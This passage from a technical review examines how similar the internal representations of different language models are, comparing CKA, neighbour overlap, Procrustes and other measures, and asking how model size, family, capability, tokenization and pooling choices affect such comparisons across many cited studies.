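Two sizes of Llama 2 show the more usual pattern. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, and Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers of width 5,120, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. CKA was high between many of their layers, especially those at similar relative depths, and the best matches ran in order from the first layers to the last.

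Gu and colleagues wanted to transfer skills from the larger model to the smaller one. Earlier methods had copied or adapted weights, which fit poorly between models of different shapes. Gu and colleagues took the heatmap as evidence that layer outputs are more compatible between models than weights are. The heatmap's pattern looked very similar before and after they applied their alignment procedure.

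The comparison covers less than a doubling in size, uses only one kind of input, and includes no model from another family as a control. It shows that the order of the layers stays the same across this difference in size, but not that shared family is the reason.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how models from different families arrange representations of emotions, using rank correlation instead of CKA. Among 15 pairs of instruction-tuned models, the most similar were Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.919. But Jalouzot and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as a distilled family, meaning that its smaller models learned partly by imitating larger ones. Some of the similarity within families may therefore come from distillation.

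Murphy and Brostow give the best estimate of the effect of size. They compared activations and also vectors that give, for each word, the direction at a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. In late layers, the mean CKA of these vectors over 207 cross-family pairs was 0.78.

Within families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised this score by 0.05. Most of the increase came from models below about a billion parameters, and the scores of larger models levelled off. Gemma 3 was again an outlier, at 0.66 to 0.71. The increase is small, and the result concerns influence on the output, so it may not carry over exactly to ordinary representations. The size trend may also depend on how researchers calibrate scores for chance. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026)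 notes that calibration has largely removed such trends for measures of global similarity.

### Size against exam scores

Hu and colleagues tested size against capability directly. Their result does not concern the word representations themselves, but the shifts that context causes in them. For a word w, the shift is

**shift(w) = representation of w in a context − representation of w in a neutral template**

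The contexts are the six templates from the between-concept comparison, including a neutral one, "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Each of the other five gives about 1,000 shifts from the neutral context, one per word, and CKA measures how similarly two models arrange these shifts. Centring removes any movement that all the words share, so the score depends on how context moves some words differently from others. Two models can have very similar word representations but arrange the shifts differently, because a shift may be small compared with the distance between two words.

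Hu and colleagues compared every other model's shifts with those of Qwen2.5-32B, which they chose as the reference because it had the highest score (83.3%) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. A model's CKA with the reference correlated strongly with its MMLU score (r = 0.779, p < 0.001). The correlation between CKA and model size was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.314, p = 0.236).

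They also used the Grassmann distance, which measures how closely the main directions of variation in two sets of shifts line up. With this measure, similarity to the reference correlated at 0.808 with MMLU and at 0.665 with size, both significant. Capability was the better predictor with both measures, but the finding that size hardly matters is specific to CKA.

Only 16 models can be compared with the reference, because the six Pythia models have no MMLU scores. Size and MMLU correlate at about 0.56 across these 16. A standard test that accounts for this correlation gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between 0.779 and 0.314, so the gap is probably not just noise if the models count as independent observations.

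The models are not independent data points. The three smaller Mistral models descend from Mistral-Small-24B, and all four have high MMLU scores, from 70.7% to 80.7%, although their sizes range from 3 to 24 billion parameters. If this lineage resembles Qwen2.5 for a reason unrelated to capability, all four models will still strengthen the correlation between similarity and capability. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are also near duplicates, with identical MMLU scores.

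Family could also distort the comparison, since five of the 16 models are smaller versions of the reference model. If belonging to the same family raises similarity, that alone would not create the correlation with capability, because the five Qwen2.5 models average 65.6% on MMLU, close to the 64.7% average of the other 11. But it would weaken the correlation with size, because the Qwen2.5 models are smaller, with a mean of 5.2 billion parameters against 9.4 billion for the rest. Part of the contrast between size and capability could therefore come from the choice of reference.

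Repeating the analysis with Mistral-Small-24B as the reference would be a simple check. It would also test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis more directly, since the hypothesis predicts that capable models resemble each other, not just one particular model.

The hardest confound is training data. To separate capability from size, the analysis needs models of similar size with different scores, and the study has several:

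| Model | Year | MMLU | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 45.3% | about 1.8 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 2023 | 48.2% | 2 trillion tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 66.7% | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 74.2% | 18 trillion tokens |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2025 | 76.1% | cut down from a 24B model and trained to imitate it |

The models with higher scores are generally newer and were trained on far more text or with a strong teacher model. Newer training sets may also resemble each other more, for example because they include more code and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B could then be closer than Llama-2-7B to Qwen2.5-32B because its training text was more similar, and its higher exam score could be a side effect of that text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a confound between capability and data quality.

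### Clusters instead of inner products

Family matters much more in a comparison of token clusters than in most CKA scores. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Linear Concepts* that CKA can miss differences in how models group tokens. They call these groups concepts and compare them with a measure called concept-based alignment.

For each layer, they collect the representations of 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences and compress them to 50 dimensions with a method that tries to preserve each token's neighbourhood. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense regions with at least 50 tokens. Each token receives a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in every cluster. If P is the table of memberships, the similarity of tokens i and j is

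**s(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ |P(i, c) − P(j, c)|**, summed over all clusters c.

Concept-based alignment is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two models' values of s(i, j), averaged over all pairs of tokens. It does not require matching one model's clusters to the other's.

If every token belongs fully to one cluster, the score is the share of token pairs that both models group together or both models separate. Suppose model A groups four tokens as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while model B groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The groupings match on three of the six pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4), so the score is 0.5.

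Specht and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B. Both comparisons showed a broad diagonal band of high scores, so layers at similar relative depths grouped tokens in similar ways. The main difference between the 8B and 32B models was a longer middle block in the larger one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B have the same nominal size, but the scores between them were substantially lower, with only a weak diagonal and a faint middle block.

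Other researchers, by contrast, report high CKA scores across families. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the mean pairwise CKA among 14 models from eight families was 0.83 on reasoning problems that most of the models solved and 0.90 on problems that most of them failed. Hu and colleagues found scores above 0.7 for most of the pairs they plotted.

The results don't necessarily conflict. A few high-variance directions can determine CKA, so two models may share a broad layout but differ in where their finer boundaries lie. Specht and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, where linear CKA was nearly uniform over most of the middle layers while their own measure showed finer structure.

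The two scales aren't comparable, either. Debiased CKA has an expected value of 0 for unrelated representations, but two unrelated clusterings with 50 equally large clusters each would agree on 96% of token pairs by chance, because most pairs fall into different clusters in both. In a typical layer, the clustering algorithm also leaves more than half of the tokens unclustered. These tokens have memberships near zero, so the formula counts any two of them as alike, and the score partly reflects which tokens are unclustered in each model.

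The evidence for a family effect includes only one cross-family pair. Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, unlike the Qwen3 models, so Specht and colleagues had to match stretches of characters and average the memberships of the tokens inside them. This step could lower the score between families even if the underlying groups were as similar as those within a family. The contrast is large enough that a real family effect is likely, but more pairs would be needed to estimate its size.

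The same study shows how much common ancestry can matter. Other researchers made the Tulu 3 models by training Llama-3.1-8B further in several stages. Scores between Llama-3.1-8B and the Tulu 3 models stayed above 0.8 at corresponding layers, higher than is typical between separately trained models.

### Release date across 43 models

Jalouzot and colleagues test several possible causes of similarity against each other in one analysis. The 2026 version of their paper compares 43 models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters, drawn from ten families, including non-transformer families such as Mamba.

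They ask which grammatical properties organise a model's representations, and whether these properties carry the same weight in two models. Their inputs are about 7,700 artificial sentences that vary in 12 features, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of particular words. For each layer, instead of computing CKA, they fit a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences' representations from the differences in their features. They then scramble one feature at a time and record how much worse the predictions become. The resulting importance scores make up the layer's linguistic signature.

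One study compares whole models by lining up their layer signatures from first to last, stretching the sequence where one model reaches a similar stage later than the other. It then applies the same method at the level of whole models, predicting the differences between them from family, release date, parameter count, depth, amount of training text and type of architecture.

Release date was the strongest predictor of similarity, followed by family. Parameter count, training text and depth contributed less, and the type of architecture contributed little. Within a family, representations changed in similar ways from layer to layer, even when the models differed greatly in size.

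Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a proxy for the general development of language models, because design choices and training methods changed together over the years. A date can't cause similarity by itself, so the result doesn't show which of these changes matters. Capability may be one of them, but their analysis doesn't measure it.

The 43 models also provide fewer than 43 independent data points, because developers often release a whole family at once. Release dates therefore vary mostly between the ten families and only slightly within them. In one example, the closest match to a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B came from Mamba-790M and the most distant from Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is much nearer to Pythia-6.9B in size and design. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so their match could reflect shared training text as easily as similar release dates.

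The analysis covers only one kind of sentence, and its formulas predict distances poorly in the first and last layers. It also measures something different from CKA, because two models could give the same weight to every grammatical feature and still arrange the sentences differently. Its results are still consistent with the clustering results, which show that family matters more than size.

### What the designs can separate

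Size and family are the easiest factors to separate, because developers release the same family in several sizes. Brown and colleagues vary size within one family, and Murphy and Brostow estimate the effect of size within five. Specht and colleagues hold size constant and compare two 8B models from different families. But models in a family share a tokenizer, a training set, a design and sometimes a teacher model, and none of these studies shows which of these shared features makes their representations similar.

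Capability is much harder to isolate. Within a family, it usually rises with size. In Qwen2.5, for instance, MMLU scores increase at every step from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Pythia, Brown and colleagues found that layers within a model became more alike as size increased to a billion parameters, but the models also became better at predicting text, and either change could explain the trend. Models of equal size from different families can differ in capability, but they also differ in training data and usually in age.

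A cleaner test would compare checkpoints of a single model, saved at different points in its training. Its size, design and tokenizer would stay fixed while its capability grew. EleutherAI has published checkpoints for its Pythia models, so a researcher could measure whether later ones are more similar to a fixed set of models from other families. Capability would still rise with the amount of training, but size and family could not explain a change in similarity.

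## Do other similarity measures give the same answer?

Other similarity measures often rank the same pairs of models differently, so a claim that one language model is unusually similar or dissimilar to the rest can depend on the measure. Much of the disagreement arises because CKA gives most of its weight to high-variance directions and depends on the distances between inputs, whereas mutual k-NN overlap depends only on the order of those distances. Both measures show that layers at similar relative depths tend to match, so this finding depends less on the choice of measure.

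### Eleven models and four measures

Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, gave an early and systematic warning that different similarity measures may not give the same answer. They compared 11 base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J, OPT and Pythia. For each prompt, they took the final token's vector at the last layer. The prompts came from Winogrande, a commonsense test in which the model picks which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

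The study used these measures alongside CKA:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotate or reflect one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measure the distance that remains |
| Aligned cosine similarity | Apply the same rotation, then average the cosine between each prompt's two vectors |
| Norm of the difference between similarity matrices | Tabulate the cosine between every pair of prompts in each model, subtract one table from the other and take the size of the result |
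| Jaccard similarity | For each prompt, divide the number of nearest neighbours that the two models share by the number that appear in either list, then average |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Tabulate the similarity of every pair of prompts in each model, then compute the rank correlation between the two tables |

Jaccard similarity is close to mutual k-NN overlap but gives lower numbers. If two lists of ten neighbours share seven texts, the overlap is 0.7 and the Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

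The main comparison used the first four measures to rank 55 pairs of models. Although none of these measures changes under rotation or uniform scaling, the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.35 on Winogrande. On HumanEval, where Klabunde and colleagues added two versions of Llama trained on code, it was 0.65. These figures don't include CKA, but the measures still disagreed when the researchers centred the vectors and added CKA and RSA.

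The choice of measure can change which models stand out as dissimilar. On Winogrande, Falcon stands out by Orthogonal Procrustes and Jaccard similarity. By the other two measures it is much less unusual, and GPT-J and OPT look more dissimilar instead. Orthogonal Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity differ here even though they use the same rotation, because prompts with longer vectors count for more in Procrustes, while the cosine ignores length.

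The measures may disagree less than a correlation of 0.35 suggests. If most pairs have nearly equal scores, small errors will change their ranking. That could also explain the better agreement on HumanEval, because the models saw very different amounts of code in training and probably differ more on those prompts. The study also used fewer prompts than coordinates, so a rotation can easily fit well by chance. It covers only the last layer, and the measures might agree better in the middle of the network.

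### High-variance directions

The earlier four-prompt example, in which model B lacks the axis that separates prompts 3 and 4 in model A, shows how one direction can take over the score. Stretching the axis that the two models share by a factor s in model A gives

**CKA = s² / √(s⁴ + 1)**

Stretching the axis tenfold raises CKA from 0.707 to 0.99995, although B still places prompts 3 and 4 on the same point. The stretch also reduces A's effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of its variance. A common estimate is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. This ratio falls from 2 to 1.02, so A is now almost one-dimensional for CKA.

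Orthogonal Procrustes has the same weakness in a milder form. If both representations are first scaled to the same total size, the best rotation gives an overlap of s / √(s² + 1), which rises from 0.707 to 0.995. The final overlap is about a hundred times further from 1 than the CKA score is, because Procrustes weights each direction by its standard deviation, while CKA uses the variance. The stretch also changes which prompts are nearest neighbours. Before it, prompt 3 is closer to prompts 1 and 2 than to prompt 4. Afterwards, prompt 4 is its nearest neighbour, as in model B.

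High-variance directions can also lower CKA between representations that hold the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, only because they duplicate different units. For example, if one copy of model A has its first coordinate repeated ten times and another has its second coordinate repeated ten times, each copy can be recovered exactly from the other, but their CKA is only 0.198.

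Language models do have a few coordinates with extremely large values. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found them in all five models they surveyed, with magnitudes far above the median. Centring removes a large value that is the same for every input, but one that varies between inputs acts like the stretched axis.

Before training a small model to imitate a larger one, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B. CKA between middle layers reached 0.99, even though the smaller model scored 24.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the larger one scored 82.9%. A few coordinates with large values produced most of this similarity. CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle block of layers, so it could hardly distinguish one possible layer match from another.

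When the researchers removed the large coordinates, the best-matching layers moved closer to equal relative depth. This suggests that large coordinates can hide diagonal structure as well as inflate scores. Even after the removal, layers 16 to 26 of the larger model were never the best match for any layer of the smaller one. Large coordinates also affect other measures. After a linear map brought the smaller model's vectors to the larger model's width, their average cosine similarity with the larger model's vectors was 0.88 with the large coordinates and 0.29 without them.

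When most of the variance in both models' representations lies in one or two directions, CKA mostly compares those directions. When this is true of only one model, the maximum possible score is low. For example, if one model has all its variance on one axis and the other spreads it evenly over 100, CKA cannot exceed √(1/100), or 0.1. This could account for some of the very low scores reported between families, including those for the Gemma models, although nobody seems to have checked this directly.

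The simplest remedy is to remove the extreme coordinates before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this when comparing a model's representations of clean and altered text, dropping the five coordinates with the highest variance. A researcher can drop the same five from both sets of representations when they come from one model, but has to choose the coordinates separately when comparing two models, because their coordinates don't correspond.

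Dropping coordinates makes the score depend on the choice of axes, so it is no longer invariant to rotation. Removing the directions of highest variance instead would avoid this. The large coordinates may also be useful to the model. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model to match the larger one's internal vectors, leaving these coordinates out of the target lowered the small model's final accuracy from 11.3% to 5.6%. It seems safest to report the score both with and without them.

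### Moving a group of inputs

CKA is also sensitive to a few unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, work out how much damage they can do. Start with a centred representation and make a copy. In the copy, leave a group S in place, containing a fraction ρ of the inputs (at most half), and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

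**ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √(effective dimension)**

where x runs over all the inputs. Leaving one input behind while the others move is equivalent to moving that input alone, because centring removes any shift that all the inputs share. With 2,048 prompts, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 10/2,047, or about 0.005. Two representations that agree perfectly on 2,047 prompts could therefore score close to zero because of the last one.

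Davari and colleagues tested CKA on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They moved some of the classifier's representations of 10,000 images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only if it was moved a long way.

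They then retrained networks to produce chosen tables of CKA scores, including some that formed comical pictures, while keeping the networks' outputs almost the same. In one case, every layer scored as similar to every other layer, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Retraining had moved the representations of some images from a single class away from the rest, as in the theorem, although the researchers had not specified this change.

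These results show that CKA can mislead, but not how often. The networks were image classifiers, and the researchers either moved the points directly or trained the network to manipulate the score. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that these transformations may never arise in many applications. But they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown, as is the case for many of the language models in cross-family studies. They recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures.

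Using a nonlinear kernel does not necessarily make CKA less sensitive to moving a group of points. In an artificial test with two clusters of 10,000 points each, moving one cluster lowered CKA below 0.2 with both a linear kernel and a kernel that falls off with distance. CKA was unaffected with a kernel narrow enough to count only very close pairs, but that kernel had been much less informative in earlier tests.

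CKA also misses some changes that matter. Davari and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues (2021), who removed low-variance directions from representations and found that CKA barely changed even when simple classifiers trained on the reduced representations became significantly less accurate.

### The same neighbours at different distances

Even without extreme coordinates or outliers, CKA and neighbour overlap could disagree because they require different things. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible kinds of agreement by strength. From strongest to weakest, two models can have:

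1. the same distance between every pair of inputs
2. the same distances after uniform scaling, which corresponds to a CKA of 1
3. the same distances after scaling and adding a constant
4. the same order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest
5. the same ranking of the other inputs by their distance from each input
6. the same k nearest neighbours for each input

If two representations agree exactly at one level, they also agree exactly at every level below it. A CKA of exactly 1 therefore guarantees identical neighbour lists, though representations with identical lists don't necessarily have a high CKA. This guarantee doesn't extend to approximate agreement, so two representations with a CKA of 0.95 can have many different neighbours.

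Mutual k-NN overlap and CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of models. Suppose model A spreads 1,001 prompts evenly over ten directions. Model B places every pair of prompts at almost the same distance, with tiny differences that keep the distances in the same order as in A. Every prompt has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so mutual k-NN overlap is 1. But B's variance is spread almost evenly over 1,000 directions, of which A uses only ten, so CKA is about √(10/1,000), or 0.1. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, a distortion that preserves the order of distances can bring CKA close to zero when the inputs vary along far fewer directions than there are inputs.

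Debiased CKA would still be 1 in this example, because adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't affect it. It can fall when the distortion changes the squared distances nonlinearly, for example by compressing large distances more than small ones.

A difference in training objective could cause such bending. Shi and colleagues analyse two idealised models that both learn which inputs tend to occur together but use different loss functions. With enough data, the two models rank all the distances in the same order, but a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant of the training setup. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. This compresses the larger distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the models are trained on.

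Real models don't seem to differ mainly in this way. Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with 8 language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each of the 136 pairs, they fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a scaling factor and a constant, then with any curve that preserves order. In the median pair, the curve explained a further 0.04% of the discrepancy at mid-depth and 0.12% at the last layer. It explained less than 10% in every pair. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which inputs are close together, which no change of scale can correct.

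This makes it less likely that low CKA scores come from models whose representations match in everything except the scale. The check compared vision models with language models, so it would be worth repeating between two language models. I expect bending to matter even less there, since most language models train on the same next-token objective.

Disagreement about individual distances can also produce the opposite pattern, a high CKA with many different neighbours. Shi and colleagues show that if B's squared distances equal A's plus independent random errors, CKA is approximately

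**1 / √(1 + σ²/ς²)**

where σ is the typical size of an error and ς is the typical size of an entry in A's centred table of squared distances. If the errors are a third as large as those entries, CKA is still 0.95. But the tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours of a text may be at almost the same distance from it, so much smaller errors could swap them. CKA averages such errors over the whole table, while neighbour overlap depends on the few that fall near the edge of each list.

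Local measures can also depend more on which inputs are used. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version with a narrow kernel needed 30,000.

### Tests with a known answer

Disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is better, because nobody knows the true similarity of two language models. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by creating sets of models whose relationships are partly known. The benchmark applies 24 measures to 14 network designs for text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether models with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models trained on different data, and the last checks whether it rates nearby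 layers of a model as more similar than distant ones.

CKA had the best median rank of all 24 measures on the text models, but it ranked eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. For language, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that correlates two centred tables of distances.

CKA's first place comes from doing fairly well overall, and other measures beat it on individual tests. The results for BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative illustrate this:

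| Test | CKA | Orthogonal Procrustes | Aligned cosine | Jaccard | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Trained on true or random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Trained with or without giveaway clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Trained on altered or unaltered text | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
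| Nearby or distant layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first two rows and the last show correlations, and the other three show how well the scores separate the groups. Higher is better in every row. Aligned cosine similarity almost perfectly separates models by how many of their training labels were random, while Jaccard similarity is the best in this table at detecting reliance on giveaway clues. None of these measures reliably tracks differences in accuracy. All of them identify nearby layers, which fits the finding that diagonal structure appears with more than one measure.

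The results also depend on how the vectors are prepared. A version of Procrustes that keeps the overall size of each representation scored 0.86 on the random-label test, while a version that equalises sizes scored 0.49. Size therefore carries information useful for this test, and CKA discards it by design.

The benchmark provides the best available support for using CKA on text, but it omits the cases that matter most for cross-family studies. Only one of its three text models, SmolLM2-1.7B, is a decoder-only language model. The other two are BERT and a variant of it. Except in the layer test, the comparisons use only the final hidden layer. All of them are between versions of the same design, so they don't test whether CKA ranks Llama, Qwen and Gemma correctly when their widths and extreme coordinates differ.

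### Matching the measure to the question

A researcher who wants to know whether two models are similar has to decide what kind of similarity matters:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do the models share their main directions of variation? | linear CKA, preferably debiased |
| Does one model's arrangement fit the other's after a rotation? | Orthogonal Procrustes |
| Do the models order the distances between inputs in the same way? | RSA with a rank correlation |
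| Do the models place the same inputs closest together? | mutual k-NN overlap or Jaccard similarity |
| Can one model's vectors be predicted from the other's? | linear regression, tested on new inputs |
| On which inputs do the models agree? | a score for each input after alignment |

*Contravariance Theory* also shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes (after scaling) and by a form of linear regression. A low CKA does not guarantee low scores on these measures, as the example with repeated coordinates shows. When CKA is low, a regression test can show whether the models hold different information or only weight it differently. Researchers should also check how many directions produced a high score.

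CKA can't answer the last question in the table, because it gives a single score for the whole set of inputs. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotate the representations of many models into one shared space. They can then measure how closely the models' vectors agree on each new input.

They did this for 12 language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Within the shared space, the models' coordinates had an average correlation of only about 0.5. Yet for nine of the models, an input's vector was closest, out of 300 candidates, to the same input's vector in another model at least 85% of the time. The same alignment can therefore look mediocre when measured by how closely positions agree, but excellent when measured by how often an input can be recognised.

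The other three models, all from Qwen2.5, reached only 55 to 70%, with Qwen2.5-1.5B the lowest. Extreme coordinates could be the cause, and repeating the alignment without them would be an easy test.

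## How much do tokenization and the choice of prompts change the result?

The choice of prompts can change which models look most alike, and extreme inputs can remove diagonal structure altogether. In one comparison, changing the rule for turning tokens into rows halved the CKA score. Rewording the instructions around a fixed set of questions seems to matter much less.

### Matching the rows

CKA compares two models row by row, so row i has to stand for the same thing in both. This is easy when each row is a whole prompt. It is harder when each row is a token, because tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of pieces. One model may read "1989" as a single token while another reads "198" and "9", an example from *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary of features for several language models. Suppose two such tokenizers split the sentence "The wall fell in 1989." like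 this:

| Row | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | wall | wall |
| 3 | fell | fell |
| 4 | in | in |
| 5 | 1989 | 198 |
| 6 | . | 9 |
| 7 | | . |

The first model produces a matrix with six rows and the second a matrix with seven, so the CKA formula doesn't apply. Dropping the last row of the second matrix would make the sizes equal, but row 6 would then represent a full stop in one matrix and a "9" in the other. In a longer text, every later row would also be off by one.

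Models with the same tokenizer can be compared token by token, without pooling. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models (the design Mamba uses) this way. Mutual k-NN overlap was high at corresponding depths, so the match between depths doesn't depend on pooling.

Models from different developers rarely share a tokenizer, though their vocabularies have much in common. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that the overlap between tokenizer families often exceeds 60%. Researchers who compare such models have several ways to make the rows match:

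| Method | Rows in the example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1 | The only vector that can reflect the whole text | All earlier positions |
| Mean over tokens | 1 | Something from every position | Word-level detail, and equal weights for the same word in both models |
| Mean over each word's pieces | 5, without the full stop | A separate vector for every word | Differences between the pieces of a word |
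| Matching stretches of characters | 6 | Nearly all token-level detail | Positions inside a stretch |

Klabunde and colleagues chose the last token because every model uses its vector to predict the next token, so it should have a similar role in each. But the result can then depend heavily on how the texts end.

Taking the mean avoids this, but weights the same word differently in the two models. In the example, the year supplies one of six vectors in model A (17%) and two of seven in model B (29%). Averaging the vectors within each word makes the weights equal, but model B computes its vector for "198" before it reads the "9", so the average mixes a vector for an unfinished number with one for the complete number.

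Matching by characters can avoid this too. The algorithm in *SharedSAE* goes through all the token sequences together. When the next tokens differ, it extends whichever sequence has covered the least text until all of them have covered the same characters. In the example, it would match "1989" with "198" plus "9". A researcher could then compare the representations at the last token of each matched stretch, where both models have processed the same text.

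The algorithm works well on ordinary text. With the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-2 and Gemma, the average chunk of text had 364 to 374 tokens and about 348 matched positions. It fully aligned 99.92% of the chunks.

Another option is to use only words that are a single token in every model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) includes this check in a study of how word frequency relates to nearest-neighbour overlap, and the results stayed consistent. This is reassuring for studies of single words, but the restriction probably excludes many rare words.

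### Changing the pooling but not the models

The clearest test of pooling compares models that have no vocabulary in common. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models of the same design, each trained on one of nine languages. For all 36 language pairs, they gave the two models translations of the same sentences and computed linear CKA at the last layer. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of one language.

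| Pooling | CKA, correct pairs | CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Mean with more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| One row per matched word | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Using words instead of whole sentences roughly halved the score. Some of the drop probably comes from sample size, since there are more words than sentences and plain CKA tends to be higher with fewer rows. But rescaling each average against its shuffled score still gives 0.65, 0.71 and 0.34. The drop may be smaller for two models that read the same English text, because Zhou and colleagues had to use software to estimate which words were translations of each other.

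Averaging token vectors doesn't always improve on using the last token alone. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) varied only which token vectors they used from one language model, Qwen3-14B. They asked the model to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions, then used debiased CKA to compare its final layer with a vision model that received the images.

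The mean over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The mean over the tokens in the model's reply scored 0.410, higher than any single reply token. The difference is likely because the vectors for early prompt tokens contain no information about the rest of the prompt, so averaging dilutes the later vectors, which reflect more of it.

The choice of tokens therefore more than doubled the score for the same model and captions. Comparing two language models on generated tokens is harder, though, because each model writes its own reply and the two no longer process the same text.

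Mean pooling can also make a text's length affect its similarity to other texts. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a component shared by all tokens plus a random part. Averaging keeps the shared component while the random parts partly cancel, so longer texts end up closer to the shared component and to each other. For texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

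**1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))**

where ρ is the squared size of the random part divided by that of the shared component. With the values in their simulation, ρ is about 41. Two texts of 100 tokens then have an expected cosine of 0.71, while a text of 100 tokens and one of 333 have 0.79, even though all the differences between tokens are random.

The effect was large in real models. On 164 programming problems, the ratio of token counts explained 52 to 75% of the variance in how close programs in other languages seemed to Python. Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA instead, which depended much less on length in their tests. But they computed CKA on individual tokens, so their result doesn't cover studies that average the tokens first.

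Centring reduces this problem for pooled CKA by removing the component the vectors share. Mutual k-NN overlap with cosine distance is usually computed without centring. If the vectors are uncentred means, the longest texts will tend to appear on most neighbour lists in both models, which would raise the overlap.

### How tokenizers affect what models learn

The tokenizer also affects what a model learns, so even perfectly matched rows would not remove its influence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenizers on the addition of six-digit numbers. One splits numbers into groups of three digits, as Llama 3's tokenizer does, and the other turns most numbers into single tokens. Only the model with the three-digit tokenizer learned features that track a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

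Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. A language model predicts one token at a time, so its tokenizer determines how much of an answer it must compute in each step. They trained models that used different tokenizations for input and output, and found that differences in the models' internals depended on how the output was tokenized and hardly at all on how the input was. Aligning the input tokens therefore can't correct for this effect.

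Numbers are probably an extreme case, since tokenizers treat them so differently. A broader test could use the 14 models from *TokSuite* (2025), which have the same initial weights, design and training data but different tokenizers. *TokSuite* measures their behaviour rather than their representations. Computing CKA between these models would show how much the tokenizer alone lowers the score, which comparisons between families can't show.

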